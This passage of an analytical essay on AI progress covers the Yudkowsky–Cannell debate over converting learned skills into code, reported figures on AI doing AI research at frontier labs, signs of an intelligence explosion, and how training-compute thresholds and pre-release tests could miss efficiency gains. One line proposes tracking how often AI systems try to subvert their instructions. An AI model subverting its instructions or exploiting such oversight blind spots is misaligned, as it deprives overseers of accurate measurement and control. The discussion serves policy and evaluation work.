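How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on the delay between generations of neutrons. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, each generation was 1.0006 times the size of the last (k = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time needed to build chip factories and complete long training runs slows AI progress in a similar way, but rewriting existing software could bring gains almost at once.

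The evolutionary argument is stronger evidence that better minds bring large returns than that converting learned skills into code would. Modern humans differ from *Homo erectus* partly in having larger brains, which is closer to adding hardware than to rewriting a program. The history of inventions shows that people lacked a way to rewrite their minds, but not how much they would have gained from it.

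*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) quotes and disputes a later argument by Yudkowsky that bears more directly on code. A neuron can take part in about 100 sequential steps per second, and a chip in about a billion. Some tasks need very few operations if they can run in a long sequence, but a huge number if they must run in parallel. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled designer could build general intelligence that uses fewer total operations than a brain. If so, networks that imitate the brain's parallel style are wasteful, and a program could be much more efficient.

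### Cannell's case for efficient networks

Cannell, an engineer, replies that counting operations gives the wrong result. In one clock cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can run either one step of an ordinary program or tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of simple neural network operations. A program that runs one step at a time therefore leaves most of the chip unused. The break-even points for Nvidia's B200 support this, but the objection matters little for arithmetic, where code would still be millions of times faster.

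Cannell also thinks that software rarely lags far behind hardware. Each new generation of chips let programmers write better video games, and they soon reached its limits. Even clever programming couldn't make a modern game engine run on a graphics card from 2000. Likewise, hundreds of millions of years of evolution have repeatedly produced similar circuits for intelligence, and AI researchers have rediscovered them. A design several orders of magnitude better on current chips would therefore have to be very unusual and hard to find. Cannell knows of possible improvements worth perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but expects AI to need much of that just to reach human level.

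One commenter on Cannell's post argued that Einstein achieved far more in science than an average person with a brain of about the same size, which suggests that better software can make a big difference. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that none of the 100 billion people who have lived was ten times better than John von Neumann. Another commenter objected that if animal brains are also efficient, Cannell's argument would seem to rule out the leap from apes to humans. Cannell attributes that leap to language and culture, which let people pass on what they learned, and thinks it can happen only once. A third commenter expected software alone to bring a gain of one to three orders of magnitude, probably over 6 to 12 months instead of days.

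The chess experiments are evidence against a short lag. A 1994 desktop processor was fast enough to play at Kasparov's level, but the engine that could do it didn't appear until 22 years later. Language models have also improved a great deal since Cannell wrote in April 2023. If their efficiency has doubled every six months, it has grown about 160-fold, so the networks of 2023 were far from the best their hardware could run. But Cannell's main claim was about sudden improvements, and these gains came from many small steps. Most of the gains also came from better networks, which fits the view that networks are a good form for intelligence, even if nobody has found the best ones yet.

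### How much AI research AI already does

AI now does enough research to speed up AI development, without rewriting its own skills as code. Anthropic began publishing regular figures on this in September 2026, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Reuters's summary of them, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March. AI worked with people on more than 90 per cent of it, but was not fully autonomous in any part. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

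OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Its agents can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but still do very little high-level planning. AI judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research where a person had to choose the next step. Claude matched that person's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

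The best estimate of the effect on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining data at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

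A developer moving at twice the old pace gains an extra ten months of progress every ten months. Converting many reasoning steps to code would provide about the same gain, but only once and only in running costs. If efficiency now doubles every three months instead of six, the three scenarios equal 1.5, 5 and 12 months of progress at the new pace, so conversion matters less as other progress speeds up. But faster progress also makes an attempt at conversion more likely, since a company with 30,000 agents could assign thousands of them to the problem.

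Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated research would quickly lead to general superintelligence. A model gets good at what it can practise, and for most work, such as negotiating or running a company, the records it would need for practice don't exist. Simulations can't replace them, because an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether success in its simulation would carry over to real customers or voters. Reed also argues that past gains in efficiency came largely from better data, not better algorithms.

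Reed's objection applies even more strongly to conversion. Code that replaces a learned skill contains at most what the network had already learned and what the code's author could work out by reasoning. Such code can make an AI negotiate faster, but it doesn't give the AI any new experience of negotiating. A large gain from conversion would therefore appear first in areas where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, software and AI research.

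### Signs of a coming jump

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Existing tests are not enough to forecast one, and most information about automated research comes from what companies choose to publish. Testing is also becoming more difficult, according to the rest of the title of a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

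Even good access leaves some questions open. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In a document published in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

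Researchers have proposed more regular measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at signs visible from outside, including test scores, revenue and the price of computing power. That price should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than factories can increase the supply.

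None of these would distinguish conversion from other progress, but conversion should leave traces of its own. An agent would use fewer and fewer tokens for the same tasks while its weights stayed the same, and a growing share of its runs would need no model call. Companies would buy more ordinary processors and memory relative to accelerators. If researchers produced a program that predicted text as well as GPT-2 with far less computation, that would be a warning too, probably well before anyone could convert a frontier model. Most of these signs would appear in a company's internal records, so outsiders would see them only if the company had to share them.

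### Training-compute thresholds and tests before release

Several laws use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need special scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations is below that threshold. If its owner then adds tools worth a fivefold increase in training computation, it performs like a model at the threshold on the tasks where the tools help, although its recorded training computation has hardly changed.

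Conversion would be just as hard to notice this way. Suppose an AI with 100 billion active parameters wrote 14 billion tokens while converting its skills, a thousand times as many as Claude used to find the 3-SAT algorithm. That would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03 per cent of the EU's threshold, and writing code is not training anyway. Forethought thinks rules based on computing power are still a useful start, but that rapid software progress would quickly make them outdated for the leading developers. It suggests that companies regularly disclose their rate of software progress to trusted outsiders, and commit not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent rate, unless they have specific protections in place.

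Testing before release has a related weakness, because it measures a model with particular tools and a limited budget. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $10. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A determined user can expect to pay about $10,000 for one success. A 17-fold saving would cut that to about $600, which many more people could afford, even though the model has learned nothing new.

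Evaluators can allow for such gains by testing with a much larger budget than users have at release and by giving the model time to write its own tools. They would also have to repeat the tests when an agent's library of code has grown substantially, even if its weights haven't changed. In Microsoft's system, the share of faults that code handled alone rose from zero to 45 per cent in eight months, so an evaluation done at release would have been out of date by then. Tests tied to public release also miss systems that developers run only inside the company, where AI research takes place and where a large efficiency gain would probably be used first.
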